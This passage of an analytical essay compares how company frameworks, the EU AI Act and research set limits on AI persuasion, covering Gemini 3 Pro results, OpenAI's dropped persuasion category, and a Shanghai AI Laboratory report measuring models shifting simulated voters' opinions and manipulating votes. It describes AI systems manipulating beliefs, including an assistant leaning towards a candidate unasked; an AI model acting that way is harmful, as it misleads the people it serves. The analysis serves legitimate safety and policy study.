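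Google's decisions are hard to check because its threshold has no number. Outside researchers questioned its Gemini 3 Pro results, but even if they and Google agreed on the size of the model's effect, nobody outside the company could say how close the effect was to the threshold.

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked risk categories. At the highest level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. This limit concerned the size of a model's persuasive effect, but the framework described it in words rather than numbers. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying,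 and investigations of influence operations.

There is a reasonable case for this change. The revised framework is meant for severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, and persuasion usually works gradually and partly wears off. A petition signature also reveals little about the model and a lot about how someone used it. But restrictions on customers work best in cases like the campaign bot, where a customer wants to persuade people. If a general assistant leans slightly towards one candidate without being asked to, no customer has broken a rule.

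*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, tested how far ten recent models shifted the opinions of "voters" played by language models. The average shift ranged from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini 3 Pro. Because no people took part in these tests, the results don't supply the measurements of human belief change that these frameworks lack. The report separately summarises an older experiment with people on nine controversial topics.

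Testing persuasion on models is much cheaper than testing it on people, though models may give way to arguments that people would resist. The persuading models succeeded in 82% to 99% of the opinion tests, where any shift in the desired direction counted as a success. Their ranking also depended on the task. Doubao-Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model, had the lowest success rate at changing opinions (82.2%) but the highest in a second test, on manipulating a vote (94.4%). A model could therefore stay under a cap based on one of these tests and exceed a cap based on the other.

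Liu and colleagues report that a new training method cut opinion shifts by up to 62.36%. The method makes the listener harder to persuade rather than restraining the persuader. They used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train two Qwen models to change their opinions less. The larger model's average shift fell from 3.29 to 1.68, or by 49%. For the smaller model, they report a fall from 3.56 to 1.34, or 62.36%, but the eight results behind the 3.56 figure average 3.33, which makes the reduction about 60%.

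This training could be useful for AI agents that negotiate or shop for someone, since other agents will try to talk them into things. It doesn't directly help the pension saver. It also rewarded the models for keeping their position on subjects where they held strong views, whether or not the persuader had a good argument. By the Bayesian standard, ignoring good evidence is as serious a reasoning error as falling for a trick.

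The table compares all these limits. For laws and company policies, it refers to the versions described above.

| Limit | Size, means or harm | Number stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference penalty (Carroll and colleagues) | size | weights for a simulation, no cap |
| Path-specific objective (Farquhar and colleagues) | none of these, only the incentive | no |
| Influence budget (Kanwal and Tran) | size, with a separate rule on factual errors | symbols without values |
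| AI Act, Article 5, manipulative techniques | means and harm, with size in words | no |
| AI Act, Article 5, vulnerabilities | exploitation and harm, with size in words | no |
| General-purpose AI code | scale and harm | no, signatories set their own levels |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | size and harm | no |
| OpenAI, 2023 | size | no |
| OpenAI, 2025 | mainly certain uses | no |
| Shanghai tests (Liu and colleagues) | measure size between models | scores, with no limit attached |

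The only entries with numbers come from simulations and from models talking to models. The laws don't necessarily need numbers, because a judge can apply a word like "appreciably" to one case at a time, after hearing what the chatbot told the saver, what he understood and what he lost. But a training run has to score millions of replies automatically, so a developer who wants to train a model to respect Article 5 has to turn its terms into numbers. Two developers could choose very different numbers while both believing that they comply.
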